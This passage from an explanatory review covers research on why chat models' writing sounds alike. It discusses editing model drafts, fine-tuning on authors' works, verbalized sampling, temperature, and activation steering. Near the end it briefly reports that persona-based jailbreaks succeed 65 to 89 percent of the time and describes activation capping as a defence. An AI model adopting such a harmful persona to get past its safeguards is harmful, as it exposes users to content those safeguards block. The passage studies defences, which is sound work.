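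LUAR was trained on human posts from Reddit, and its scores may reflect features that few readers care about, such as consistently clean punctuation. A second open model produced a wider range of scores, from 0.417 to 0.576, so the size of the gap depends on the model. Neither study tested fine-tuning.

### Editing the model's draft

People can also try to restore their own voice by editing a model's draft. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), 81 people worked on texts for which they considered personal style important, such as wedding vows and apology letters. They wrote some alone. For others, they supplied the details, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a draft, and they edited it until it sounded like them.

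The editing partly worked. As measured by LUAR, it moved the drafts about half a standard deviation towards the participants' unaided writing, and more towards each participant's own style than towards other people's. Some participants changed "assistance" to "help", or "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" to "an amazing man", but others added clichés of their own.

Yet the edited texts remained much closer to the model's writing than to the participants' unaided writing. They were also more alike than texts people had written alone, though less alike than the raw drafts. Because the unaided texts were written for different tasks, the comparison with them probably understates how much of each person's style editing restored. The difference in tasks is less likely to explain why different people's edited texts were so alike.

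The participants rated their edited texts just as representative of their style as the ones they had written alone, and 58 of the 81 said they would prefer to work this way in future. They may have missed the remaining traces of the model, or LUAR may measure things that don't matter to them. Either way, writers who are satisfied with their drafts have no reason to keep editing, so the texts will stay alike.

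This also affects DITTO, because most participants in its email study made their demonstrations by editing GPT-4 drafts. Some demonstrations probably kept traces of GPT-4's voice, and the models would then have learned those traces as part of the participant's style.

### Training on an author's complete works

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that training can remove the assistant's voice. The researchers chose 50 acclaimed authors, including Virginia Woolf, Haruki Murakami and Sally Rooney, and recruited 28 writers, nearly all from American graduate programmes in creative writing. For each task, the writers received twenty excerpts by one author, a description of the author's style and a summary of a passage from the author's work. They then turned the summary into 200 to 450 words in that author's voice. Three writers imitated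 each author, and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each imitated every author once from the same instructions.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon then fine-tuned a separate GPT-4o model on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into passages, had GPT-4o describe the content of each, and trained the model to write the original passage from the description. They left the passage used in the writing task out of the training data. The method is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, but it used, on average, 583 times as much text as the prompts contained.

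The 28 writers also served as expert judges, alongside 131 lay readers, but never judged their own work. None of the judges knew which texts came from a model. Three experts and five lay readers judged each pair, and each group chose a winner by majority vote. The table shows how often the AI text won.

| Comparison | Experts | Lay readers |
|---|---|---|
| Writing quality, prompted models | 17.3% | 56.0% |
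| Writing quality, fine-tuned GPT-4o | 62.2% | 68.9% |
| Closeness to the author's style, prompted models | 28.0% | 47.3% |
| Closeness to the author's style, fine-tuned GPT-4o | 81.1% | 80.0% |

Experts preferred the human text in 82.7 percent of comparisons when the models were prompted, but preferred the AI text in 62 percent after the models were fine-tuned. The reversal was even larger for GPT-4o, whose text they had preferred in only 12 percent of comparisons when it was prompted.

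Lay readers clearly preferred AI writing only after fine-tuning, although the paper's summary describes them as consistently preferring it. With prompted models, they leaned slightly towards the human texts on style. On quality, they preferred the AI texts 56 percent of the time, which with 150 pairs is within the margin of error of an even split.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tested this with a larger group of 516 college-educated readers. These readers preferred the prompted models' text to the human text on quality, but had no significant preference on style. The researchers estimate that after the models were fine-tuned, a general reader had an 80 percent chance of choosing the AI text for style and a 70 percent chance for quality. For experts, the figures are 74 and 58 percent. The paper also gives the experts'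 preference on style as an odds ratio of 8.16. This looks larger than 74 percent because it divides the odds of choosing the AI text, about 3 to 1, by the odds of choosing the human text, about 1 to 3.

Fine-tuning removed many signs of machine writing. The AI detector Pangram flagged 97 percent of the prompted texts but only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted texts, experts disliked those that Pangram scored as most likely to be AI-written. Stylistic features, chiefly the density of clichés, explained 16 percent of that link, so most of what the experts disliked in these texts remains unexplained. After fine-tuning, the same features explained almost none of the link.

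The experiment tested imitation, so it doesn't show whether models write better than novelists. Chakrabarty and Dhillon concede that trained writers may not be good mimics. The model also learned from the author's complete works, while the writers received twenty excerpts, although they could choose authors they already knew. And a 450-word passage can't show whether a plot or a character would stay convincing over a whole book.

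### What lay readers and experts reward

The judges had to explain their choices, so their tastes can be compared. Lay readers most often praised a text for flowing well, being organised or easy to follow. They described emotional effect in general terms, such as "moving" or "powerful". One complained about "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for long sentences.

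Experts wrote longer explanations, averaging 126 words compared with 79, and quoted lines more often. They discussed the narrator's perspective and whether images were specific, and they objected when a text explained what the characters' actions already made clear. Two experts independently judged the same pair of Annie Ernaux imitations, and both criticised the same one for explaining too much.

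Experts also agreed with one another much more than lay readers did. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, experts scored between 0.41 and 0.67, and lay readers between 0.07 and 0.22. When lay readers agree so little, their majority verdict depends partly on who happened to judge the pair.

These lay readers' tastes matter for preference tuning because developers rarely hire novelists to rate answers. If raters shared those tastes, a reward model would learn to favour clear, smooth prose over prose that takes effort to read, whatever style the user asked for.

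Expertise doesn't remove this bias entirely. When one of the writers learned that a model had written some of the texts they preferred, they admitted they had looked mainly for readability and worried that they had chosen the easier text over the more original one. Another saw little difference between the uniform voice of AI and the pressure towards uniformity in American writing programmes.

### Cost, consent and copyright

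Chakrabarty and colleagues report that fine-tuning GPT-4o on one author and generating 100,000 words cost between $25 and $276, with a median of $81, or about 0.3 percent of what the writers in the study would charge for a manuscript of that length. These figures exclude the work of turning raw passages into a coherent book. Readers did not like the results more when an author had more text to train on, so complete works may not be necessary.

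A service with many users would also have to store a separate set of weights for each one and retrain it as new writing arrives. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by leaving the model unchanged. The method measures the model's errors in predicting the next words of an author's past texts. It then estimates how training to correct them would change the model's predictions for the current prompt, and adds that change to the token scores as the model writes. On paper titles, news headlines and tweets, it did about as well as SFT, and in a controlled comparison it came close with less than 7 percent of the computation. But those texts are very short, and the score counts words shared with the author's actual text, which is a crude measure of voice.

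Training a model to write like someone takes only a few texts, so it would work just as well on another person's emails, without their consent, as on one's own. With published authors, the dispute is mainly about copyright, which in the United States doesn't protect a style as such. Whether copying is fair use depends partly on how it affects the market for the original work, and Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that readers' preference for the fine-tuned texts is directly relevant to that effect. But their readers chose between anonymous excerpts, and book buyers often look for a particular author's name. Chakrabarty and Dhillon bought the books they used, have not released the models and do not endorse training on copyrighted work.

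### Whose variety the model learns

Training a model on one author replaces the assistant's voice with that author's, but doesn't by itself widen the model's range. Sixteen stories by a model trained on Marilynne Robinson might sound nothing like a chat model's usual stories but still sound like one another, as Robinson's own pages do. If a thousand people each had a model in their own style, their emails would differ more from person to person, but each person's drafts could be as repetitive as before. In the studies of DITTO and of the 50 authors, judges chose which of two texts was better or closer to the author, so neither study shows how much a model's answers to one prompt vary.

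Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, studied how fine-tuning on examples from many people affects the variety of a model's answers. They measure variety with the collision probability $C$, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. For longer texts, $C$ is the average similarity between two answers. They then divide the model's $C$ by that of the people it should imitate. A ratio of 2 means that the model has half as many effective answers as the people do, and a ratio below 1 means that it varies too much.

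If $p$ is the distribution of human answers and $q$ the model's, then

$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

With unlimited examples, the SFT loss equals this divergence plus a constant, so a model trained to the minimum loss must write with as much variety as people do. The ideal RLHF model can still be narrow, however much preference data the developer collects.

For open-ended writing the bound is loose. Suppose people tell twenty jokes equally often, so that $C(p)$ is 0.05, and the divergence is 0.01. The model's collision probability could be as high as 0.15, which is what it would be if the model told fewer than seven jokes equally often. Divergence also adds up over tokens. At 0.01 per token, a 200-token answer has a divergence of 2, and the bound then allows any amount of variety.

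Fine-tuning on few examples can make a model's answers less varied. Suppose people give each of two answers half the time. One model trained on a small sample might learn a split of 80 to 20, and another a split of 20 to 80. The two splits average to the correct one, but each model gives the same answer twice in a row 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for people. But a model that starts with its probability spread too widely can remain too varied after a little training.

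Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small chat models on answers to three large opinion surveys. Three started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth started close to the human level, became much too narrow after a little training (with a ratio of 2.2 on one survey), and then recovered. Beyond about 3,000 examples, all four were within 10 percent of the human level on every survey. In a second experiment, which used human solutions to programming problems, two models started out too uniform and two too varied, and fine-tuning moved all four towards the human level.

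Olmo 3 lost much of its variety during SFT, on examples that came largely from chat models. SFT evidently doesn't have to narrow a model if the examples are varied and numerous enough, so the source of Olmo 3's examples is a more likely cause. However, Skobelev and colleagues did not train the same models on chat-model answers for comparison, and they tested survey answers and code rather than stories or essays.

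Each of their 3,000 examples was also a single choice from a list. Prose can vary in far more ways, so a model would probably need many more examples, from many writers, before its range approached that of the people who wrote them. DITTO's seven texts can teach a model how one person sounds, but are far too few to teach it the full range of what even that person might write.

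## Prompts that ask for a range of answers

Most people who use a chat model can't retrain it, but they can change its settings or word their requests differently. Raising the temperature setting, which evens out the odds among possible next words, helps less than one might expect.

### Why a higher temperature is a weak remedy

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, measured how strongly a model can favour one answer. They told GPT-4o to choose among a few options in stated proportions, such as 70 percent A and 30 percent B, and recorded the probability it gave each option. On some of these tasks, the log-odds of the favourite over the runner-up exceeded 14, or odds of more than a million to one.

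Temperature divides log-odds by $T$, and a 70/30 split has log-odds of 0.85. Reaching that split from log-odds of 14 would take a temperature of about 17. OpenAI's interface allows at most 2, which would still leave odds of about 1,100 to one. A temperature of 17 would also make longer texts incoherent, because it applies to every token. A nonsense token that was a million times less likely than the right one would appear almost half as often, and there are thousands of such tokens.

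Raising the temperature within the permitted range helps only a little. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o for fitness product ideas and found that a higher temperature did not make them as varied as people's. Earlier studies of older models found similar results. *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (2024) found that stories generated at higher temperatures were slightly more novel and slightly less coherent. In *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025), a score combining originality with quality rose and then fell as temperature increased, and the turning point depended on the task.

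Raising the temperature can help, especially from a low setting. *Generating Diverse Hypotheses for Inductive Reasoning* (2024) found that GPT-4o-mini proposed more distinct rules to explain a set of examples at higher temperatures, but settings above 1.0 brought no further advantage.

### Verbalized sampling

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed typicality bias as a cause of the sameness, also proposed a remedy called verbalized sampling, which changes only the prompt. The user asks for five jokes about coffee instead of one, each with its probability, and then picks one at random, either with equal chances or in proportion to the stated probabilities. The user can also set a ceiling in the prompt, such as "probabilities below 0.1". With Gemini 2.5 Flash, lower ceilings produced more varied answers.

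Their argument for it starts from a completely collapsed model, which returns the same text every time it gets the same request. Asked for one joke, such a model always tells the most likely joke. Asked for five, it always returns the most likely list, and drawing evenly from that list gives each joke a chance of one in five. Asked for jokes with probabilities, it still returns one fixed text, but this text now contains weights $p_1, \dots, p_k$ for the jokes $y_1, \dots, y_k$. Drawing in proportion to the weights gives

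$$P(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \, \mathbf{1}[y_i = y]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[y_i = y]$ is 1 if the two jokes are the same and 0 otherwise. If the list contained every possible joke, and each weight equalled the joke's probability under the base model, the draws would reproduce the base model exactly. If each weight is off by at most ε, so is the result.

The proof shows that a list with probabilities could represent the base model's whole distribution. Zhang and colleagues choose the weights that make the equation true, so the proof doesn't establish that a chat model will give the right probabilities. A list of five jokes also leaves out every other joke the model could tell.

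One test, using the question "Name a US state", compared the stated probabilities with how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. GPT-4.1's probabilities diverged from the web frequencies by 0.14, compared with 0.44 for a list with equal weights. That is encouraging, but a model may be able to reproduce how often people write about each state without being able to do the same for jokes.

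### What the tests found

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on poems, stories and jokes, with models that included GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. They collected thirty answers for each prompt. When they requested a list, they made six calls for five answers each. The table shows the average embedding distance between answers, multiplied by 100.

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
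|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| One answer, then "another" in the same conversation | 14.9 | 26.0 | 57.6 |
| Five answers | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five answers with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |
| Five with probabilities, after step-by-step reasoning | 25.8 | 38.2 | 62.9 |

When a model was asked for five answers with probabilities, the answers were 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as answers requested one at a time. Asking for a list without probabilities achieved about 60 percent of that gain for stories, two thirds for poems and nearly 90 percent for jokes. The scores count every answer on a list equally and ignore the stated probabilities, which the proof uses as weights. Asking for probabilities could therefore have raised the scores only by changing what the model wrote.

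Average quality, as scored by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fell slightly, by about one point out of 100 for poems and jokes and three for stories. The change varied widely between models. GPT-4.1's poems dropped from 68.6 to 63.7, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's poems, which it scored itself, had the largest rise, from 60.6 to 69.7.

The paper also reports a 25.7 percent improvement in human evaluation scores. These scores measure how different two texts are, on a scale from 1 to 4, not how good they are. The reported improvement matches only the poems, whose average rose from 1.90 to 2.39. Stories rose from 2.74 to 3.06 and jokes from 1.83 to 3.01, though plain lists of jokes had already reached 2.93. The study had only thirty pairs per method for each kind of text, and a single person rated most of them.

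Another headline figure is that verbalized sampling recovers 66.8 percent of the base model's diversity. It comes from one model, the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3. The base model scored 22.5 for diversity when asked for single answers, and the score fell to 5.3 after DPO. Verbalized sampling raised it to about 15, which is two thirds of the base model's level, but the increase restored only 56 percent of the diversity lost in training. Some of the base model's variety also came from bad answers, which are not worth recovering.

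In a more practical test, more varied questions appeared to make better training data. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 1,000 competition mathematics questions by each method, then fine-tuned small models on them. Qwen2.5-7B solved 27.2 percent of its test problems before this training. It solved 26.1 percent after training on questions requested one at a time, 30.5 percent with questions from plain lists, and 32.7 percent with questions from verbalized sampling.

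Tests found that verbalized sampling did little harm to accuracy or safety. On 300 factual questions, the answer that the model rated most probable was correct 33 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for a single direct answer. However, this result applies to someone who takes the top answer, and a user who draws at random from the list, as the method intends, will sometimes draw a wrong one. On 353 harmful requests, six models refused 97.5 percent of the time with verbalized sampling and 98.2 percent without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

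### Do the probabilities matter?

Later work casts more doubt on asking for probabilities than on asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers to simple questions that have many answers. With the plain request, GPT-4o had covered 93 percent of the possible answers after giving 100. Asking for probabilities as well lowered its coverage to 87 percent, but raised Llama 8B's slightly, from 92 to 94 percent.

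Zhang and colleagues' original prompt did worse than either version, at 78 percent for GPT-4o. A plain list request, apparently also placed in the system prompt rather than the user's message, reached only 76 percent. The position of the instruction mattered much more than asking for probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues found that larger models gained more variety from verbalized sampling and lost less quality. Newer models also gain variety, but their quality sometimes drops. In *Creative Priming* (2026), the method lowered an AI judge's score from 90.6 to 83.2 for GPT-5-nano and from 89.7 to 85.2 for GPT-5.4. The models were told to pick answers from the tail of their distribution, which may explain part of the drop, since unlikely answers are often worse.

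### When every list is the same list

The argument for verbalized sampling implies that a fully collapsed model returns the same list every time, so two people who ask for five coffee jokes would get the same five.

Average distance falls only slightly when answers repeat. Five jokes told six times each would still score 83 percent as high as thirty jokes that all differed equally from one another. Repetition is easier to see when the model names US states. Asked directly, Claude 4 Sonnet named California 95 times in 100 and covered only two states. With verbalized sampling, it named California 5 times and covered 20 states. But those hundred answers came from five calls that each returned twenty, so unless a call repeated a state, all five returned the same 20 states.

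Asking for more answers in the same conversation avoids this, because the earlier answers are in the model's context. On questions of this kind, this method raised Claude 4 Sonnet's coverage from 61 to 80 percent of the possible answers. It doesn't make answers more varied across users, because each user starts a new conversation.

Different users get different lists only if their requests differ, and adding a persona is one way to vary them. Deng and colleagues had a model generate ten ideas for fitness products, one after another, in each session, and gave some sessions the persona of an ordinary person, such as a "Zumba-loving college student". The personas made sessions differ more from one another but made the ideas within each session more alike, because every idea had to suit the same persona.

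They countered this by having the model write ten short titles, make them more different from one another, and then expand them into full ideas. Combining this method with the personas produced more varied ideas than people did at the same task. They repeated the experiment with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol and reached the same conclusions.

This evidence is better than most because Deng and colleagues sorted the ideas into categories instead of relying on embeddings. An embedding model had given two human suggestions to eat more fruit a similarity of only 0.37, but a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope 0.71. Their results still cover only one kind of product, and a persona that produces unusual ideas for gym equipment may produce stereotypes when the subject is politics.

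*Creative Priming* uses "creative primers" to vary answers between calls. It generates eight primers for each request and sends each to the model separately. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the primers produced 665 distinct clusters of answers, and verbalized sampling produced 540. Combining the methods, by sending each primer with a request for eight answers and their probabilities, produced 1,269 clusters, nearly twice as many as the primers alone. This result would be expected if lists add variety within a call and primers add it between calls.

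Users can also specify how each answer should differ. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of email agents, required many rewordings of the same requests. A model asked for one at a time kept reusing a stock opening, so the study asked for six per call, gave each a different framing, and favoured the candidate whose opening words were least common among the rewordings already kept.

Rewording a question can make a model's answers more varied. Jang and colleagues tested this on five open-ended survey tasks with four small models, and rewording multiplied the effective number of answers by about 2.7 on average. Random changes to the prompt's spaces, punctuation and opening phrase, which didn't alter its meaning, raised that number by only about 1 percent.

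### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

Asking a model for many answers in one prompt works better than repeating a prompt that asks for a single answer, and Jang and colleagues' main finding helps explain why. They asked GPT-4o 200 times to pick a number from 1 to 5 with equal probability, and it gave the same number in 94.3 percent of calls. When they asked for uneven probabilities, such as 70/30, it gave one option at least 98 percent of the time for all five splits they tested. When asked for a random number from 1 to 100, the model answered 42 in 78 percent of calls. When told not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52 percent of calls. Similarly, when researchers ban the names that models usually give characters in stories, the models overuse other names instead.

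The instruction affects the model's answer, but the model treats a request for a distribution as a request for the most likely option. When the researchers changed the target split between A and B from 70/30 to 30/70, its single answer switched from A to B. When the target was 50 percent for 1 and 50 percent for 5, it always chose 1.

Across five such tasks, an average of 52% of the model's answers would have had to change to match the target distribution. Showing the model its past answers, naming its bias or having it reason through a sampling procedure lowered this error to 43% at best. When the model instead described the distribution in a single call, the error was 3%. A plain list of examples worked as well as stated probabilities, which fits the results for jokes.

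This contrast is less surprising than it looks, because the prompts stated the target and the model could describe it by doing little more than repeating the numbers. The harder test used 100 questions from American opinion surveys and required the model to know how people answer. Asking GPT-4o each question once for each of 100 personas gave an error of 0.46. Asking once for the distribution of answers gave an error of 0.22, less than half as large but still considerable. Verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for the distribution.

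The personas failed partly because each tended to repeat the same answer. The researchers asked each persona the same question fifty times, and in 57 percent of persona-question pairs the answer never changed. Shuffling the options and rewording the question lowered the error from 0.46 to 0.36, which may be useful in simulations that need a separate answer from each persona.

Models get worse at sampling with post-training, though base models aren't good at it either. For OLMo-2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, the error rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after verifiable rewards. Jang and colleagues also enlarged the weight change from SFT by a quarter, which raised the error from 0.32 to 0.41, so the size of the update matters as well as the training stage.

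A user can get around the problem by asking the model to list the options, then picking one at random with a computer or a die. This works well for survey answers and US states, but less well for a novel, because a writer who wants one chapter drawn at random from five has to generate all five. Zhang and colleagues also found that longer lists contained worse answers.

### How much variety can a prompt recover?

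Zhang and colleagues conclude that tuned models keep much of their variety and that prompts alone can bring it out. Karouzos and colleagues, who followed Olmo 3 through its training, conclude that the collapse in variety "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning by any change made after training. These claims conflict as worded, but the experiments behind them hardly overlap.

Karouzos and colleagues tested only one remedy after training, which was to stop the model from reasoning before it answered. They never reworded a prompt, for example to ask for lists, personas or probabilities, and they cite another paper on temperature. Their results show that the loss of variety is in the weights and that removing the reasoning doesn't undo it, but they leave open whether a different prompt could.

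Zhang and colleagues changed the prompt and measured the responses. The model could list five coffee jokes when asked for five, so much of the variety missing when it is repeatedly asked for one must still be in its weights. Training fixes how a model answers a given request, and a different request can draw out answers that the first almost never would, though the range of answers to the first request stays as narrow as before.

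But these prompts recover only part of the variety lost in tuning. Even with verbalized sampling, Tülu 3's answers were a third less varied than its base model's. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) provides separate evidence that prompting alone leaves some good answers unused. Its method puts some of the base model's original layers back into the tuned model. With the same verbalized sampling prompt, the restored models in three families gave a wider range of answers to open-ended questions than the ordinary tuned models, and nearly all of their answers were still correct.

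Embedding distance could also make prompts look more effective than they are, as it did when Schaeffer and colleagues asked for metaphors in the style of a startling poet. The best way to settle the matter would be to give list prompts to every version of Olmo 3, discard the bad answers and count the ideas that remain, but neither side has run this experiment.

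## Steering style through the model's internal activations

Activation steering changes the numbers a model computes while it writes, without altering the prompt or the trained weights. The model's developers and anyone running a model with published weights can use it, but someone using ChatGPT in a browser can't.

### Making and adding a steering vector

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a hidden state, a vector of several thousand numbers. To make a steering vector, a researcher runs the model on texts that have a trait, such as joy, and on texts that lack it. The researcher then averages the hidden states of each group at one layer and subtracts:

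$$v = \bar h_{\text{with}} - \bar h_{\text{without}}$$

While the model writes, a program adds a multiple of this difference to the hidden state at the same layer:

$$h' = h + c\,v$$

The number $c$ sets the strength, and a negative $c$ pushes the text away from the trait.

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, and that joyful texts averaged (3, 1) and other texts (1, 2). The vector $v$ is then (2, −1). The model is about to write either "wonderful" or "fine", and its current state is (1, 1). Let the score for "wonderful" be the state's first number minus its second, and the score for "fine" be its second number. Without steering, the scores are 0 and 1, which gives "wonderful" a probability of 27 percent.

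| Strength $c$ | Hidden state | Probability of "wonderful" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | 27% |
| 0.25 | (1.5, 0.75) | 50% |
| 0.5 | (2, 0.5) | 73% |
| 1 | (3, 0) | 95% |
| 2 | (5, −1) | 99.9% |

A small amount of steering makes the two words equally likely. At a strength of 0.5, the second word is favored as strongly as the first was without steering, and stronger steering makes the text more predictable than it was originally. Steering could therefore raise or lower variety, depending on its strength. In a real model, the effect is less regular because later layers process the altered activations further.

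Preference training can add a similar vector by accident, as it did in the broken models that Li and colleagues studied.

### Emotions and other broad styles

In *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*, Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Alpaca-7B, an early chat model. They made vectors for positive and negative sentiment from Yelp restaurant reviews, for six emotions from Reddit comments, and for Shakespearean and modern English from paired sentences. Each vector was the average state for one style minus the average for the other styles in the same dataset. Recording the states took at most eight hours per dataset. An older method, which trains a separate vector to reproduce each sentence, took 100 to 150 hours and had a weaker effect on sentiment.

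The vectors were added at layers 18 to 20 and tested on 99 prompts. Automatic classifiers detected more of the intended sentiment or emotion in the steered answers to the 49 prompts that invited a personal or descriptive response. With the Shakespeare vector, the model defined happiness as a state "wherein the soul is freed from the bondage of sorrow". Steering had almost no effect on answers to the 50 factual prompts, such as who painted the Mona Lisa.

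The vectors also captured whatever else the example texts had in common. When Konen and colleagues used the vector for positive Yelp reviews and asked about a typical family's day in 1980, the answer was mostly about delicious meals. Applying a vector too strongly produced nonsense, including a character description that kept repeating the word "sadly".

Members of the same group later tested whether people notice such changes. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) had 190 people rate from 0 to 7 the emotions in texts by a version of Llama 3.

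| Target emotion | No steering | Strongest steering tested |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 |

Diallo and colleagues tested steering strengths only up to 0.35, because texts often broke down beyond that in preliminary tests. Comprehensibility was already declining at lower strengths, and joy peaked at 0.30. They recommend a strength of about 0.15. That number doesn't transfer to other set-ups, because they added vectors at every layer, while Konen and colleagues used three layers and strengths of around 1.

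Emotions also interfered with one another. Steering towards anger raised an automatic classifier's anger score only from about 0.05 to 0.2, but raised its disgust score from 0.2 to just over 0.5.

### A vector for one person's style

The food in the Yelp vector shows why the two groups of texts should differ only in style. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, come closer to this with a method called StyleVector. For each text a person has written, they have a chat model answer the same prompt in its usual voice. Both texts then cover the same subject, so taking the difference between their hidden states should remove most of the content and leave the person's style. The style vector is the average of these differences over all the person's texts.

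They tested this on six tasks from LaMP and LongLaMP, two benchmarks built from people's past writing. GPT-3.5 wrote the generic answers, and the vectors steered Llama-2-7B-chat. The alternatives were retrieval, which puts two of the person's relevant texts in the prompt, and fine-tuning a small set of added weights for each person. The table gives ROUGE-L scores, which measure how many words a text shares, in the same order, with what the person actually wrote.

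| Task | No personalisation | Better of two retrieval methods | SFT | StyleVector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 0.206 | 0.204 | 0.204 | 0.206 |
| Reddit posts | 0.130 | 0.126 | 0.130 | 0.136 |
| Product reviews | 0.138 | 0.139 | 0.136 | 0.145 |
| News headlines | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| Paper titles | 0.109 | 0.092 | 0.110 | 0.137 |
| Tweets | 0.251 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.283 |

StyleVector's clearest advantage is that it needs less storage and preparation time than fine-tuning. One vector takes up 0.01 megabytes, compared with 17 megabytes for one user's fine-tuned weights, so a service with a million users would need about 10 gigabytes instead of 17 terabytes. For the abstracts task, preparing a vector took 27 seconds per person, compared with 132 seconds for fine-tuning.

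The gains in quality are less certain. Zhang and colleagues report an average improvement of 8 percent, most of which comes from paper titles and tweets. The fine-tuned models were also weak baselines. SFT did worse than no personalisation on three of the six tasks, and DPO, which treated the person's text as better than the generic answer much as DITTO does, did worse on five. The scores measure shared wording, which is a poor guide to voice. In the paper's main example, the vector had captured a writer's habit of using colons and the words "tips for", and the steered model produced the headline "Keeping Your Teen Safe Online: Tips and Strategies for Parents".

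A vector made this way also contains the general differences between human writing and a chat model's. Zhang and colleagues found that a classifier could tell people's texts from the generic answers at every layer, but it might have been detecting machine writing rather than a particular person's style. Steering with a stranger's vector would show how much of the effect is personal. People with similar habits, such as joining the parts of a headline with a dash, had similar vectors, so the vectors do contain some individual information.

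One vector per person may be too few, because people write differently to a colleague than to a friend. *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a method that stores a separate vector for each cluster of a person's texts.

Even within one text, different aspects of style can require different steering vectors. Suppose that matching a writer's tone requires the vector (2, 3) and matching their paragraph structure requires (2, −1). The average, (2, 1), keeps the first component, which the two share, but only a third of the second component required for tone. Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026) found this pattern in Llama 3.2 3B in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* Their separate vectors for aspects such as tone, perspective, structure and figurative language shared a common part but conflicted in the rest.

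Tran and colleagues' method gives each aspect more weight where its numbers are large and where it agrees with the others. It also sets the steering strength separately for each text, raising it until the output starts to loop or fails to end, then lowering it. When rewriting Reddit posts and tweets to match another author's style, the method came closer than two single-vector methods on all three measures and with both models tested. Showing the model a sample of the author's writing also scored well, but Tran and colleagues discount that result because the model was copying the sample's words.

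### The Assistant Axis

A researcher can also make a vector without collecting any texts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that a short description of a character trait is enough to make a persona vector, because the model can generate the contrasting examples itself. Developers can use such vectors to strengthen or suppress a trait, or to monitor how strongly it is present.

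Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used this approach to look for the chat model's default voice. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 characters, from reviewers and consultants to ghosts and bards. The models answered 240 questions as each character, under five different instructions. For each character, the researchers averaged the model's hidden states over the answers that stayed in character to get a vector. They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the directions along which the characters differed most.

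The main direction was much the same in all three models, with evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end and fantastical or theatrical characters at the other. The default assistant was only 3 percent of the way along the range of characters from the evaluators' end, but it was nearer the middle on the other main directions. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the default assistant's average activations minus the average over all the characters. Traits such as "grounded" and "transparent" are close to the assistant end, while "dramatic", "enigmatic" and "subversive" are close to the other.

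The axis seems to form partly before a model is trained as an assistant. When Lu and colleagues steered base models towards the assistant end, the models described themselves more often as therapists or consultants, and less often as having a spiritual purpose. Llama's descriptions also mentioned fewer traits like "creative" and "curious". This fits Fortier and colleagues' finding that an assistant's opening words were enough to make a base model's metaphors converge.

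Steering the models away from the assistant end of the axis weakened their default persona. When Qwen was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally named Alibaba as its developer. With steering, it gave São Paulo as its birthplace. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma both switched to mystical, poetic prose, whatever role they had been given. This may be because the axis is defined so that moving away from the assistant means moving towards the average of all the characters, which has a recognisable voice of its own. To get a particular character, a developer would need that character's vector or a prompt.

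Moving a model away from the assistant end also slightly raised the success rate of jailbreaks that give it a harmful persona, although these already worked 65 to 89 percent of the time. Lu and colleagues therefore propose activation capping, which stops the hidden state from moving too far from the assistant end. It cut harmful answers to these jailbreaks by nearly 60 percent without lowering scores on four tests of ability. However, none of the tests involved creative writing. Capping might make requests for a specific authorial voice harder to fulfil, because such requests were among the messages that moved models away from the assistant end.

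### Does steering make answers more varied?

There is little evidence on whether steering makes a model's writing more varied, because the studies of emotions, personal style and characters mainly measured how close a text came to its target. StyleVector's tests could not have measured variety, since the model always chose the most likely token and so had only one possible answer to each prompt.

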